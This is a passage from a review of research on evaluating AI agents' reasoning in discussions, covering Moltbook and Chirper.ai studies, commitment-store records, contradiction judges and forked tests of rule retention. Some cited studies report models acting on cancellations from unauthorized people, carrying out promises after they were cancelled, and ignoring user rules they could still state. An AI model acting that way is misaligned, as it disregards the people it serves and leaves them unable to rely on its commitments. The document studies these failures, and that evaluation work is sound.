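Dube and colleagues found that comments deeper in a thread were on average more similar to the original post, which seems to conflict with that result. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these to measure similarity. The average rose from 0.230 for direct comments to 0.288 at the second level and 0.335 at the third. They attribute this to survivorship, meaning that threads that wander off the subject end early, so those that reach the third level were closer to it from the start. The two results are compatible, since a reply that restates the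 message above it stays on topic and adds nothing. However, survivorship also affects the comparison of argument relations, because threads with replies to comments are a small and unusual group. Finding out whether conversations stall would require following the same threads from top to bottom.

### Whether upvotes changed what agents wrote

An agent that reasons in a discussion must be able to change in response to others. Two studies of Moltbook seem to contradict each other on whether agents there do. Feng and colleagues report that agents respond strongly to upvotes, posting more after a success and drifting away from their stated personas. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that feedback had almost no effect.

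For 9,214 agents, Feng and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each agent's posts were to its description of itself, before and after its most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 before that post to 0.256 after it, and similarity fell for 71% of the agents.

Li and colleagues asked whether agents moved towards what had been popular. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and looked at the agent's next ten posts. Their measure, net progress, is

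net progress = (increase in distance from the low scorers) − (increase in distance from the high scorers).

If the next ten posts were 0.01 further in meaning from the agent's flops and 0.02 closer to its hits, net progress would be 0.01 − (−0.02) = 0.03. Li and colleagues then shuffled the scores at random among the first ten posts and repeated the calculation, to see how much "progress" would appear if votes had no effect. The real and shuffled results were nearly identical, and both centred on zero. In another test, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the one it had commented on.

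The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. An agent can abandon its persona without moving towards its own popular posts. Feng and colleagues' test has no shuffled baseline, so it can't rule out causes other than upvotes for the drift they saw. In their data, agents' similarity to their personas, a measure that doesn't involve votes, also fell from 0.509 to 0.476 over their first seven days.

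The dates a dataset covers matter even more. Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February, and they removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times. On 9 February, agents began mass-posting lines of code to claim units of a token called mbc-20. Feng and colleagues counted 356,389 such posts that day, 96% of the day's total and 57.2% of all posts in their dataset. If an agent's most upvoted post came on 5 February and it started minting tokens four days later, it would seem to have lost its persona after being rewarded, even if it never saw the upvotes.

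The claim that success made agents post more has a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma (the site's running total of approval) but fell to about 35% towards the middle of the ranking, which means that many agents posted less after their most upvoted post than before it.

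The shuffled test is the better evidence, and it gives little reason to think upvotes shaped what agents wrote, though it could have missed an effect. More than half of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data got no upvotes, so an agent's three "best" posts may have scored no higher than its three "worst". An upvote also can't influence an agent unless it appears in the agent's context window, and until about 1 March the site's checklist had no step for agents to look back at their own posts.

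### Checklists, memory and the reply that never came

Dube and colleagues inspected the full set-up of one OpenClaw agent, Corvus, to find out what reached its context window. The window held about 25,300 tokens before any post from Moltbook entered it. The system prompt took up about 9,600 tokens, descriptions of the tools 8,000, and files about the agent's identity and configuration 3,430. Most of the rest recorded its dealings with the site. A 200-token post made up less than 0.8% of the total. The instructions that Corvus fetched on each visit told it to prioritize engaging with others over writing its own posts.

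Posts that Corvus read stayed in its context window only for that session, unless it chose to write something into its memory files. Dube and colleagues conclude that agents that appear to learn from one another are mostly responding to whatever is in their context at the time. They also link other habits of the agents to the set-up. For instance, agents wrote a great deal about themselves, and their identity files sit near the start of every prompt and contain lines such as "You're becoming someone".

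Dube and colleagues give a good account of what agents could not have used, but a weaker one of what influenced them, because a text's influence isn't proportional to its share of the context window. For example, a ten-word question after a long document can determine the whole answer. They also inspected only one agent and did not test whether editing its files would change its posts.

Moltbook changed its instructions to agents over time, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to date six of the changes. On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes, which explains why accounts of the site give different intervals. It also limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community, and required them to solve a mathematical puzzle before a post became visible. Around 1 March,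 it added a checklist telling agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell from about 33,900 to 17,600.

Activity clearly shifted around several of these dates, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain. After the visits became more frequent, the share of posts that got any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to posts increasing faster than comments, but the week they measured also includes the flood of token posts on 9 February. The limits on new agents coincided with an 88% fall in first-day activity, from 32.9 actions to 4.0. That week includes the same flood, and if many of the new accounts existed only to mint tokens, they would have commented little under any rules. Even where a limit reduced commenting, the site's server may have refused the extra comments, in which case the reduction isn't evidence of how agents treat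 instructions.

The March checklist allows a more direct test of why authors stayed away, because it made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority. Authors took part in 13.1% of threads before the change and 12.7% after it, which casts doubt on the idea that the old checklist alone kept them away. However, the comparison covers only four days under the new rules, and it splits the data at 5 March, when the archive first captured a checklist that probably appeared around 1 March. Some of the "before" data may therefore come from after the change. The paper attributes the authors' absence to the instructions in one place and to the underlying models in another.

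Suppose that in the bus thread, B posts the correction about the dates while A is dormant. Half an hour later, A wakes, reads the top of the feed, comments on something else and stops, as its checklist requires. B's message never enters A's context window. Even an agent with a perfect causal model of roads and buses wouldn't have replied in the same software, so A's silence isn't evidence against its reasoning. Shallow threads and absent authors show that Moltbook was a poor place for discussion, but they don't show what the agents would have done in a better one.

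Missing memory is a weaker explanation for a poor reply when an agent comments directly on a post, because at least part of the post must have been in its context window. The best evidence that the agents only imitate discussion is therefore the large share of first comments that neither supported nor disputed anything. But a model capable of reasoning in a discussion could still have written pleasantries because it was instructed to engage with others.

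### How many accounts people steered

A person can also tell an agent what to post, so the record may partly reflect that person's reasoning. Li estimated how common this was from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its scheduler should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean, which gives a number near 0 for regular posting and above 1 for very uneven posting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were ambiguous, and 82% of all authors had posted too little to classify.

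The change of 5 February falls within Li's two weeks of data and could mislead this method. For example, an agent that posts automatically on every visit might have six intervals of four hours followed by 24 intervals of half an hour. The mean interval is 1.2 hours and the standard deviation is 1.4, so the score is 1.17, and the method counts the agent as human-influenced even though no human intervened. An agent that posts only when it finds something worth answering, which is the kind an evaluator most wants to find, would also look irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues also saw bursts and pauses in the timing of the most active accounts, but took them as a sign of automated scripts.

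Li mainly checked the method using a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which agents needed new login credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, which Li takes as confirmation that people had to bring their agents back. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the scheduled agents resumed first because they needed no manual work, which contradicts this explanation. Li also had no accounts known to be steered or unsteered against which to test the classification.

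The 54.8% is therefore a rough estimate for a minority of accounts, and it doesn't mean that people wrote 54.8% of the posts. The figure is useful as a warning that a clever rebuttal on Moltbook may come from the agent, its owner or both, and that the public record doesn't show which.

### Chirper.ai and the human comparison

Chirper.ai, an agent-only network modelled on X, removes some of this doubt. A user writes a short description of an agent, and the platform then runs the agent without the user's direct control, according to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026). The site is also much older than Moltbook. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that it opened in April 2023 and had over 45,000 accounts within months. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) draws on more than 7 million posts by 32,000 Chirper.ai agents.

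Personas also drift on Chirper.ai. Each agent's description assigns it a gender, but *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* finds that agents did not keep to the corresponding style of writing over time. This drift need not be a response to other agents, because the platform ran its agents on a pool of different models and, according to the 2023 account of the site, software gradually revised each agent's description of itself. Such a revision may also explain why an agent changes its mind.

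Researchers disagree about which of the two sites, Chirper.ai and Moltbook, gave agents a memory. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* says that Chirper.ai's agents keep one. Li and colleagues, contrary to Zerhoudi and colleagues, list Moltbook as having memory for individual agents and Chirper.ai as lacking it. An evaluator should check the files rather than rely on a published description.

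Earlier work also compared Chirper.ai with Mastodon, a network of human users, on post length, emojis, mentions, hashtags, how central users were in the network, how much personal information they disclosed, and abuse. These features can show whether agents write and behave like people online, but not whether a reply answers the claim above it. An agent could match Mastodon's users on every feature and still accept whatever date B gave. A more useful comparison would give people and agents the same posts, collect their replies in the same way and score both for whether they respond to the claims. Dube and colleagues propose something close to this, which is to apply the same methods to Moltbook and a similar body of Reddit threads.

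### From logs to experiments

Logs can sometimes show that agents were reading what was in front of them. In Moltbook communities devoted to other subjects, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood of token posts, and 305 of these were complaints. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". The token was native to Moltbook and only days old, so the models are very unlikely to have learned about it in training, and the detail must have come from the feed or from an owner. Among the communities that discussed the tokens, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 affected ones and 30 of the 60 unaffected ones. This is some evidence that what agents wrote depended on what had happened around them, though complaining about spam requires much less reasoning than weighing an argument.

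But no log contains both the Tuesday and Friday versions of B's correction with the same agent, instructions and earlier thread. Searching millions of comments for similar pairs doesn't solve this, because the agents, owners and communities differ as well as the dates.

Li and colleagues took a small step towards an experiment by posting 45 questions on Moltbook that asked agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received a valid recommendation. They conclude that the agents had no shared memory of who was influential on the site. But the lack of response to the other 30 questions can be explained in the same ways as the silence of absent authors.

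Dube and colleagues suggest a more informative experiment, in which agents store what they read on the feed and researchers check whether particular things other agents told them change their later behaviour. If so, missing memory was holding the agents back; if not, the model itself is a likelier cause. Testing the influence of upvotes also requires an experiment, with the researcher assigning scores at random, as in studies of conformity.

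The simplest way to test a single reply is to change one claim in the thread and run the agent again from the same starting point. This requires the exact text of the agent's context window, the model version and the owner's instructions, none of which are in Moltbook's public record. It also requires many runs with both the original and the changed thread, to average out randomness in the agent's word choice. Evaluators who run their own agents can save the context, model version and instructions from the start.

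## Recording who claimed what and finding contradictions

An evaluator can check saved logs for self-contradictions without rerunning anything. To do this, the evaluator builds a claim record by splitting each message into single claims and noting who made each one and whether that participant asserted, conceded, questioned or withdrew it. The evaluator then compares the claims each participant is still committed to.

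Splitting a message into claims takes some judgment. "I didn't know the roadworks had ended" contains a claim about the roadworks and another about what the speaker knew. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the claims in 227 turns of dialogue, and three linguistics students then corrected the lists. Although all three students started from the same draft, their final lists shared on average only 75% of their distinct claims. Two careful evaluators will therefore produce somewhat different records of the same thread.

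Some messages make a claim only when read with an earlier message. In an example from *CIG* (2026), which extracts claims from group deliberations, one speaker hopes their children will own guns and the next is "thinking the opposite". *CIG* therefore prompts for implied claims as well as stated ones, along with the speaker and addressee of each. The speaker is easy to identify in a forum log with stable account names, but harder to identify in group chats, for which *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) lists aliases, changes of membership and unstated audiences as unsolved problems.

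The table applies the procedure to the bus thread, with two further messages from A.

| Message | What it adds to the record | A's claims in force | B's claims in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from A | A asserts that the buses are late and that the roadworks are to blame | Buses late; roadworks to blame | None |
| 2, from B | B asserts that the works ended on Tuesday and that the buses were late on Thursday, and so questions A's explanation | Unchanged | Works ended on Tuesday; buses late on Thursday |
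| 3, from C | C asserts that nobody believes A | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 4, from another participant | A question about Thursday's delay, with no claim | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 5, from A | A concedes the Tuesday date, withdraws the roadworks explanation, and asserts that the roadworks did not cause Thursday's delay | Buses late; works ended on Tuesday; roadworks did not cause Thursday's delay | Unchanged |
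| 26, from A | A asserts that the roadworks caused Thursday's delay | The same three, plus: roadworks caused Thursday's delay | Unchanged |

After message 2, A and B disagree, but neither has contradicted themselves. After message 26, A has done so, because its denial from message 5 is still in force. (The argument classifier used on Moltbook, with its single label for conflict, would not separate these cases.)

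Whether message 26 is a contradiction depends on what A wrote in message 5. If A had only withdrawn the explanation, without denying it, message 26 would restore a withdrawn claim and not contradict any current one. Restoring it without a reason would still be strange, and an evaluator would want to know about it, so the record should keep withdrawn claims and mark each with the message that withdrew it. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a similar rule for agents' records of their own reasoning, where a revision adds an entry and never overwrites one, but they have not yet tested it.

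### The theory behind the record

The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed this kind of record in *Fallacies* (1970). Each participant in a dialogue has a commitment store, which holds the statements they have made or accepted. The participant need not believe these statements, so the idea suits language models as well as people.

Later designs store more than the claims themselves. *Risk Agoras* (2013), a system for debating scientific risks, labels each claim with its strength, so "the roadworks might be to blame" and "the roadworks are to blame" are separate entries. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) adds a shared store for what the whole group has agreed on.

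In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe worked out what a commitment obliges someone to do. A participant who asserts something must defend it if challenged, while one who concedes it only allows the other side to use it as a premise. After message 5, A doesn't have to prove that the works ended on Tuesday, but can't keep arguing as if they hadn't. If a participant's commitments are inconsistent, Walton and Krabbe also let the other side demand that the participant resolve the inconsistency.

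Henry Prakken's 2006 framework for persuasion dialogues turns this into rules for individual moves. "Claim" adds a statement to the speaker's store, and "since" adds the reasons for one. "Concede" adds the other side's statement, "retract" removes one of the speaker's own, and "why" and "question" do not change the stores. The framework also limits replies. Someone who hears a claim may ask why, claim the opposite, concede or ask a question, and someone asked why must give reasons or retract. C's remark that nobody believes A is none of these moves, so A does not have to answer it.

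These rules tell A how to withdraw a claim but not which claims to withdraw. The AGM theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, addresses this with a principle of giving up as little as possible. Let K be a set of beliefs together with everything that follows from them. To revise K by a new statement p, one removes just enough for K no longer to imply that p is false, and then adds p:

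K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ÷ stands for removing a statement and + for adding one along with its consequences. Suppose A believes that the buses were late on Thursday, that the roadworks caused this, and that finished works can't delay a bus. The last two beliefs imply that the works had not ended by Tuesday, so A must give up one of them to accept B's date. Giving up both, or deciding that the buses ran on time after all, would be excessive.

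To determine which of the two beliefs A should drop, AGM needs a ranking of how firmly A holds each one, and a thread rarely reveals this. An evaluator should therefore accept either "the roadworks weren't the cause" or "there must be a diversion still in place". AGM revision also always adds the new statement to A's beliefs, so it applies only once A has decided to trust B.

### What only looks like a contradiction

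Two claims by one agent may look incompatible when the agent has done nothing wrong. In the simplest case, the agent announces a change of mind, which withdraws the old claim. But people are often vague about changing their minds. After blaming the roadworks for a late bus, A might write that a driver shortage explains Thursday's delay better. A now prefers the second explanation but hasn't ruled out the first, and the bus could have been late for both reasons. *TWIST* (Panda, 2026), a benchmark for the memory systems of AI assistants, uses the term "uncertain updates" for signals of a possible change with no stated change, and counts flagging one as an error.

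A narrowed claim can be even harder to tell from a contradiction. *RankJudge* (2026) generates faulty conversations to test automatic judges, and one of its recipes for a subtle self-contradiction changes "primary factor" to "one of several factors". But a primary factor is usually one of several. If A first calls the roadworks the main cause and later calls them one of several causes, both statements can be true, and A may only have become more cautious. It would be safer to record this as a narrowing, and as a contradiction only if A later denies that the roadworks were the main cause.

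Quotations can distort an experiment's results when a judge counts a reported error as the speaker's own claim. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three agents that planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city, and a language-model judge counted how many of six facts each agent's output contradicted. When the agents could read one another's full messages, the average share of contradicted facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues had interpreted a similar rise in an earlier version of the study as the error spreading through the team.

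Three other judges relabelled the outputs, separating wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to somebody else. The increase in asserted errors disappeared (the change was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.046 to 0.004). Of 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 reported the wrong city as someone else's claim and none asserted it. Rodrigues withdrew the earlier conclusion. Human labels to check the judges are still pending, and in later trials the answer depended on whether both judges or only one had to count an error. Separating assertion from attribution is difficult because, for example, one planner's summary read "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)", which attributes the city to a teammate, but anyone following the plan would still fly to Lisbon.

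Claims that a participant makes while playing a role need a separate record from its own. If a user asks A to draft the bus company's reply to complaints, and the draft denies that roadworks affected the service, the denial belongs to the company. Attribution is harder if A later writes "as I said, the roadworks had no effect", because A then seems to adopt the company's position as its own. But an agent that plays a retired bus driver in every thread never speaks outside the role, so readers can fairly hold it to all its claims.

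Claims about different times can also both be true, so the record needs the date each claim is about as well as the date of the message. "There are no roadworks" on Wednesday and "the roadworks are causing chaos" on Thursday are compatible if work restarted overnight. "The buses are always late" and "my bus was on time today" are harder to judge. They conflict if "always" is literal, but people complaining about buses rarely mean it that way.

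### Language models as record-keepers

Building a record by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built PERSUASIO, a debating platform based on Prakken's rules. A language model assigns every sentence to one of the six moves, using the two previous turns as context. Further calls to a model update the stores by checking whether a new claim repeats an old one, whether a concession accepts one of the opponent's claims, and which claims a retraction removes. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own.

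The platform often misread the moves. On 60 hand-labelled sentences, ten for each move, the three models tested had macro-F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.62. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the six moves, with 1 as a perfect score. Many of the errors came from confusing "why" with "question". Neither move changes a store, so this confusion does less harm to the record than the score suggests. But GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75 on the other four moves, which do change a store.

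Robinson and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the stores themselves. The check for repeated claims is especially risky because it discards a new claim if the model finds it "semantically similar" to one already in the store. "The roadworks caused this" and "the roadworks barely mattered" are similar enough in topic that a careless check might discard the second, and the contradiction would go unrecorded. PERSUASIO's update steps also don't check a speaker's new claims against their old ones for contradictions.

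The team used the platform for 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine set-ups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. When crowdworkers compared excerpts for persuasiveness, the nine model set-ups took the top nine places. But in the ranking by wins and losses, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places (six according to the text, but five in the published ranking). The set-up that the crowdworkers found most persuasive, GPT-4o with several cooperating sub-agents and a database of arguments, came thirteenth.

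Robinson and colleagues call the win–loss ranking "logical", but a debater can avoid losing by never conceding. Each model effectively decided for itself whether it had conceded, and a debate with no concession after 40 turns was a draw. In the bus thread, A would lose if it accepted B's evidence and withdrew its opening claim, but would draw if it repeated "roadworks" for 40 turns. The results show that sounding persuasive is different from winning under these rules, but they don't show that the winners reasoned better.

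A record-keeper also has to know who may change an entry. Only A can withdraw A's claims, however many participants reject them. But the power to cancel a promise belongs to the person who received it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respect this in scripted workplace chats. In one chat, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, the assistant agrees, and somebody later cancels. Under the study's rules, only Alice, someone she has named to decide, or someone authorized by company policy can release the assistant from its promise.

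Without a stated policy, the six models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the person owed it had cancelled, typically acknowledging the cancellation and then acting anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Forgetting explains some of these dropped promises, because Qwen3.8-27B also failed to act in 31% of runs where nobody had cancelled, and gpt-6.1-sol in 17%. In another test, Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead. Five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

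Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep a written ledger of their promises. In most models, this nearly stopped them from carrying out cancelled promises. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 6% of runs, down from 67%. But in 42% to 85% of runs, the models also recorded cancellations by people with no right to cancel, and then acted on those entries. Adding a policy paragraph on who may cancel a promise helped. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases fully correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

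An agent's own record can therefore make it more consistent and still be wrong about what happened, so an evaluator should build a separate record from the thread and not rely on the agent's notes. If A wrote in its notes that it withdrew the roadworks claim because C objected, the notes are evidence of how A handled the objection, but the evaluator should record a withdrawal only if A made one in the thread.

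### Why most flagged pairs can be false alarms

Once the claims are recorded, a language model can also look for contradictions between them. Early work classified pairs of sentences. According to *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), the Dialogue NLI dataset of 2019 labelled each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) also took into account who was speaking. A dialogue model that tracks speakers' commitments should assign a contradictory sentence a lower probability when it comes from the same speaker than when it comes from a new one.

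Taking claims out of their dialogue loses information. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has a brother living out of town according to one claim and in the city according to another. Read alone, the claims might concern two brothers, but the conversation makes clear that there is only one. On 500 dialogues, half of which contained a self-contradiction, GPT-5 found 15.2% of the contradictions when it checked new claims against stored ones, and 86.4% when it also had the full dialogue. The first figure may be low partly because the store left out claims that lacked evidence. A record of a discussion has to keep such claims, since people can contradict themselves about things nobody has verified.

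GPT-5 did slightly better when given the dialogue without a list of claims. It found 86.8% of the contradictions, and 91.6% of the dialogues it flagged contained one. The list mattered more for DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, whose F1 score fell from 72.7 to 50.0 out of 100 when it had the full dialogue but no list.

Judging by its figures, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 20 of the 250 dialogues without a contradiction, or 8%. That error rate is tolerable when half the dialogues contain a contradiction, but contradictions are much rarer in real conversations. Of the 888 claims that the students labelled, only eight contradicted a source or an earlier claim, even though the researchers had added conversations that seemed likely to contain contradictions.

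Suppose an agent has made 40 claims in a long thread, which form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If five pairs are true contradictions and the judge detects 90% of them, it finds 4.5 on average. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 775 pairs, it adds 15.5 false alarms. Fewer than a quarter of the roughly 20 flagged pairs are then real contradictions. On a test set with equal numbers of contradictory and compatible pairs, the same judge would be right about 98% of the pairs it flagged.

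Comparing only claims on the same subject would reduce the false alarms. If the 40 claims fall into four subjects of ten, 180 pairs remain. At the same 2% rate, the judge would raise 3.5 false alarms alongside the 4.5 real contradictions, so more than half of its flags would be right. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) goes further. It stores each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and generally compares two claims only if they describe the same aspect of the subject in the same mode, such as fact or advice. It also skips claims that the user has asked to change. On six purpose-built conversations, it averaged an F1 of 79.8, compared with 60.4 for GPT-4o reading the whole history.

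The calculation assumes that false alarms are spread evenly over the pairs, which is unlikely. A judge will rarely flag a claim about roadworks as contradicting one about ticket prices. Its mistakes should cluster among pairs of different but compatible claims on the same subject. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which looks for conflicts between document passages, provides some evidence of this. Its judge wrongly flagged 30.7% of pairs in which one text neither supported nor refuted the other, but only 11.3% of pairs in which one text supported the other. If all 15.5 false alarms were in the 180 same-subject pairs, filtering by subject would save computing time but remove no false alarms.

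Filtering can also lose real contradictions if the program puts "the cones" and "the roadworks" under different subjects, though the similarity filter in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lost only one of 211 conflicting passages. The judge then got 95.1% of its flags right, but about a quarter of the passages were in conflict, far more than one would expect in a thread. Asking the judge how confident it was did not help to screen its flags, because on two standard test sets it reported a confidence of at least 0.85 for every conflict it flagged, including the wrong ones.

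More context helps a judge to leave harmless pairs alone, though how much depends on the model. Panda tested whether systems could tell if a draft message contradicted something its recipient had said earlier, and included harmless drafts written to look contradictory. Given only the relevant lines, Claude caught every contradiction but also flagged half of the look-alikes. With the full transcript, it caught 95% and flagged only 8% of the look-alikes. GPT-4o flagged more than half of them in both conditions. It also flagged 71% of the truly contradictory drafts when it had no record of the conversation at all, so it must have picked up on how they were worded. (Panda's company sells a memory system, which in this test almost never flagged a harmless draft but caught only 42% of the contradictions.)

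Checking 20 flagged pairs by hand is quick and is the surest way to remove false alarms. The checker should read each pair in its thread and write down why the two claims can't both be true. If the reason needs an extra premise, such as that finished roadworks can't delay a bus, the checker should check whether the agent accepted it elsewhere. Conflicts that involve a third claim like this are easy to miss when comparing pairs, and comparing every set of three would mean 9,880 combinations for the same 40 claims.

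Hand-checking the flags doesn't reveal what the judge missed. To measure that, researchers can plant known contradictions in copies of the thread and count how many the judge finds. This is more efficient than reading a sample of the unflagged pairs, because on these figures those pairs contain only about one contradiction for every two such threads. Each planted contradiction needs a matched control, such as the same reversal with "I was wrong about that" in front of it, because a judge that flags both versions is reacting to the reversal and ignoring the retraction.

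## Testing whether remembered claims still govern later replies

An agent can disregard an earlier claim without denying it, and a search for contradictions can miss this. In the bus thread, A has conceded that the roadworks ended on Tuesday and did not cause Thursday's delay. Twenty messages later, after the conversation has moved on to ticket prices and dogs on buses, somebody asks A to draft a letter to the council about Thursday. A writes a letter demanding better planning of roadworks. Because A never states in the letter what delayed the buses, a judge looking for contradictions might well pass it. But the demand makes little sense unless the roadworks were to blame.

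Nobody pushed A to change its mind, so pressure can't explain the letter. Either A had lost track of its concession, or it could still have stated it but didn't use it when writing the letter. A better memory would help only in the first case.

### One history, two questions

To find out which happened, an evaluator can use a forked test, saving the thread just before the request for a letter and running the agent twice from that point. In one branch, the evaluator asks A what it now thinks caused Thursday's delay, and in the other asks for the letter. The branches share a history, but neither contains the other's question or answer.

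The branches have to be separate because stating a commitment can change what the agent does next. *CHARM* (2026) tests whether models that play a character stay within what that character could know. When GPT-4o had to say whether the character would know something before getting a related question in the same conversation, it declined to answer much more often. A single conversation can't show whether it respected the character's limits or only stayed consistent with its earlier "no".

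Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, give formulas for the two ways in which the branches can disagree. For each of N saved histories, let r = 1 if the agent restates the commitment correctly and b = 1 if its behaviour in the other branch respects it, with 0 otherwise. Then:

SIC⁺ = (number of histories with r = 1 and b = 0) / N

SIC⁻ = (number of histories with r = 0 and b = 1) / N

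SIC stands for "state integrity collapse", the paper's term for the problem. SIC⁺ is the share of cases in which the agent can state the commitment but doesn't act on it. SIC⁻ is the share in which it acts on the commitment but can't or won't state it.

Here is an invented result for 20 versions of the bus thread.

| | Letter respects the concession | Letter ignores the concession |
|---|---|---|
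| A restates the concession | 14 | 3 |
| A fails to restate it | 1 | 2 |

A restated the concession but ignored it in the letter in 3 of 20 cases (SIC⁺ = 15%), and respected it without restating it in 1 (SIC⁻ = 5%). In total, A restated the concession in 17 cases and respected it in 15. Comparing only these totals gives a gap of 10 points, although the branches disagreed in 20% of cases. The choice of denominator also matters, because the three SIC⁺ letters are 15% of all cases but 60% of the five letters that ignored the concession. Both percentages are correct, but 60% sounds much worse.

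The test needs two controls. A letter that never mentions the roadworks is consistent with A's concession, but A might have left them out anyway. The evaluator should therefore also run the Friday version, in which A had good reason to keep its explanation and the letter should blame the roadworks. The second control puts the concession and the request in one short message. If A still writes a bad letter, the length of the conversation isn't the cause.

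### What StateTrack-Bench found

Zhu and Yuan built a benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, around the forked test. In each dialogue, the user sets a lasting rule, asks related questions that don't repeat it, and then makes a request that the rule applies to. In one failure, the user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones at $349. The rules cover numerical limits, formats, personas, remembered facts and conditional policies. Seven models each took 125 tests, with the final request coming between turn 3 and turn 12, which gave 875 scored outputs.

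The share of successful replies, which the paper calls retention, ranged from 62.4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The other five models scored between 90.4% and 98.4%. After each failure, the researchers used a copy of the dialogue to ask the model to list its instructions. In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), it could still state the rule. Those 70 cases are 8.0% of all outputs.

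Average retention hardly changed with depth, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, although the headline suggests that models gradually stop obeying rules they remember. Most of the failures therefore have little to do with the length of the conversation, at least within a dozen turns. Gemini-3.1-Pro alone accounts for 47 of the 79 failures. In 27 of the other 32, the model still remembered the rule (84.4%, 95% interval 68.2% to 93.1%), but these make up only 3.6% of outputs.

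Some of the replies counted as failures may have obeyed the rule, because a reply succeeded only if it both obeyed the rule and answered the user's request. Zhu and Yuan scored the two requirements separately on another 70 outputs. Thirty failed the combined test, and 17 of those obeyed the rule but did not answer the request. If the main results contain a similar mixture, the 88.6% figure overstates how often models ignored a rule they could recite.

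The main results also can't show the opposite mismatch, because the researchers asked the recall question only after failures. In the set of 70, where they always asked it, there were ten cases of SIC⁻ and three of SIC⁺. Six of the ten came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in the paper's example, the model refused to state its instructions. A request to list all active instructions looks like an attempt to extract a hidden prompt, so the test may have counted refusals as forgetting. Asking A what caused Thursday's delay avoids this problem.

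Each model took only 25 tests for each kind of rule, too few for fine comparisons. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of averages. One set matches the 79 failures: 93.7% for facts, 91.4% for both numerical limits and formats, 89.7% for personas and 88.6% for conditional policies. In the other set, personas do much better than numerical rules, which supports the paper's claim that exact rules are more fragile. But that set includes scores such as 90.4%, which 25 pass-or-fail tests can't produce, since 22 passes is 88% and 23 is 92%.

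GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the tested models, although the paper says that no model judged itself. This probably did little to distort the results, because when two other models rescored 200 outputs, their scores agreed closely with GPT-5.4's and ranked the tested models in the same order.

In a separate run with 40 scenarios, longer dialogues did lower GPT-5.4's retention, from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50. Another run left out Gemini and used only numerical, format and conditional rules. At turn 50, the six models stated the numerical rules correctly every time but obeyed them in 79.2% of cases. All five failures involved counting something within the reply, such as its words. Counting words while writing them is hard for models, so these failures may be weak evidence of whether a remembered claim about roadworks would shape a letter.

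### A second forked test, with and without requests to improve

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) used longer tasks and included a condition in which the user only said "Continue." Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight firm requirements. After each of the first five turns, the model was asked to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation. Average accuracy was 97.3%, but the brief was still in the context window, so this tests whether the model could find the requirements there more than whether it remembered them.

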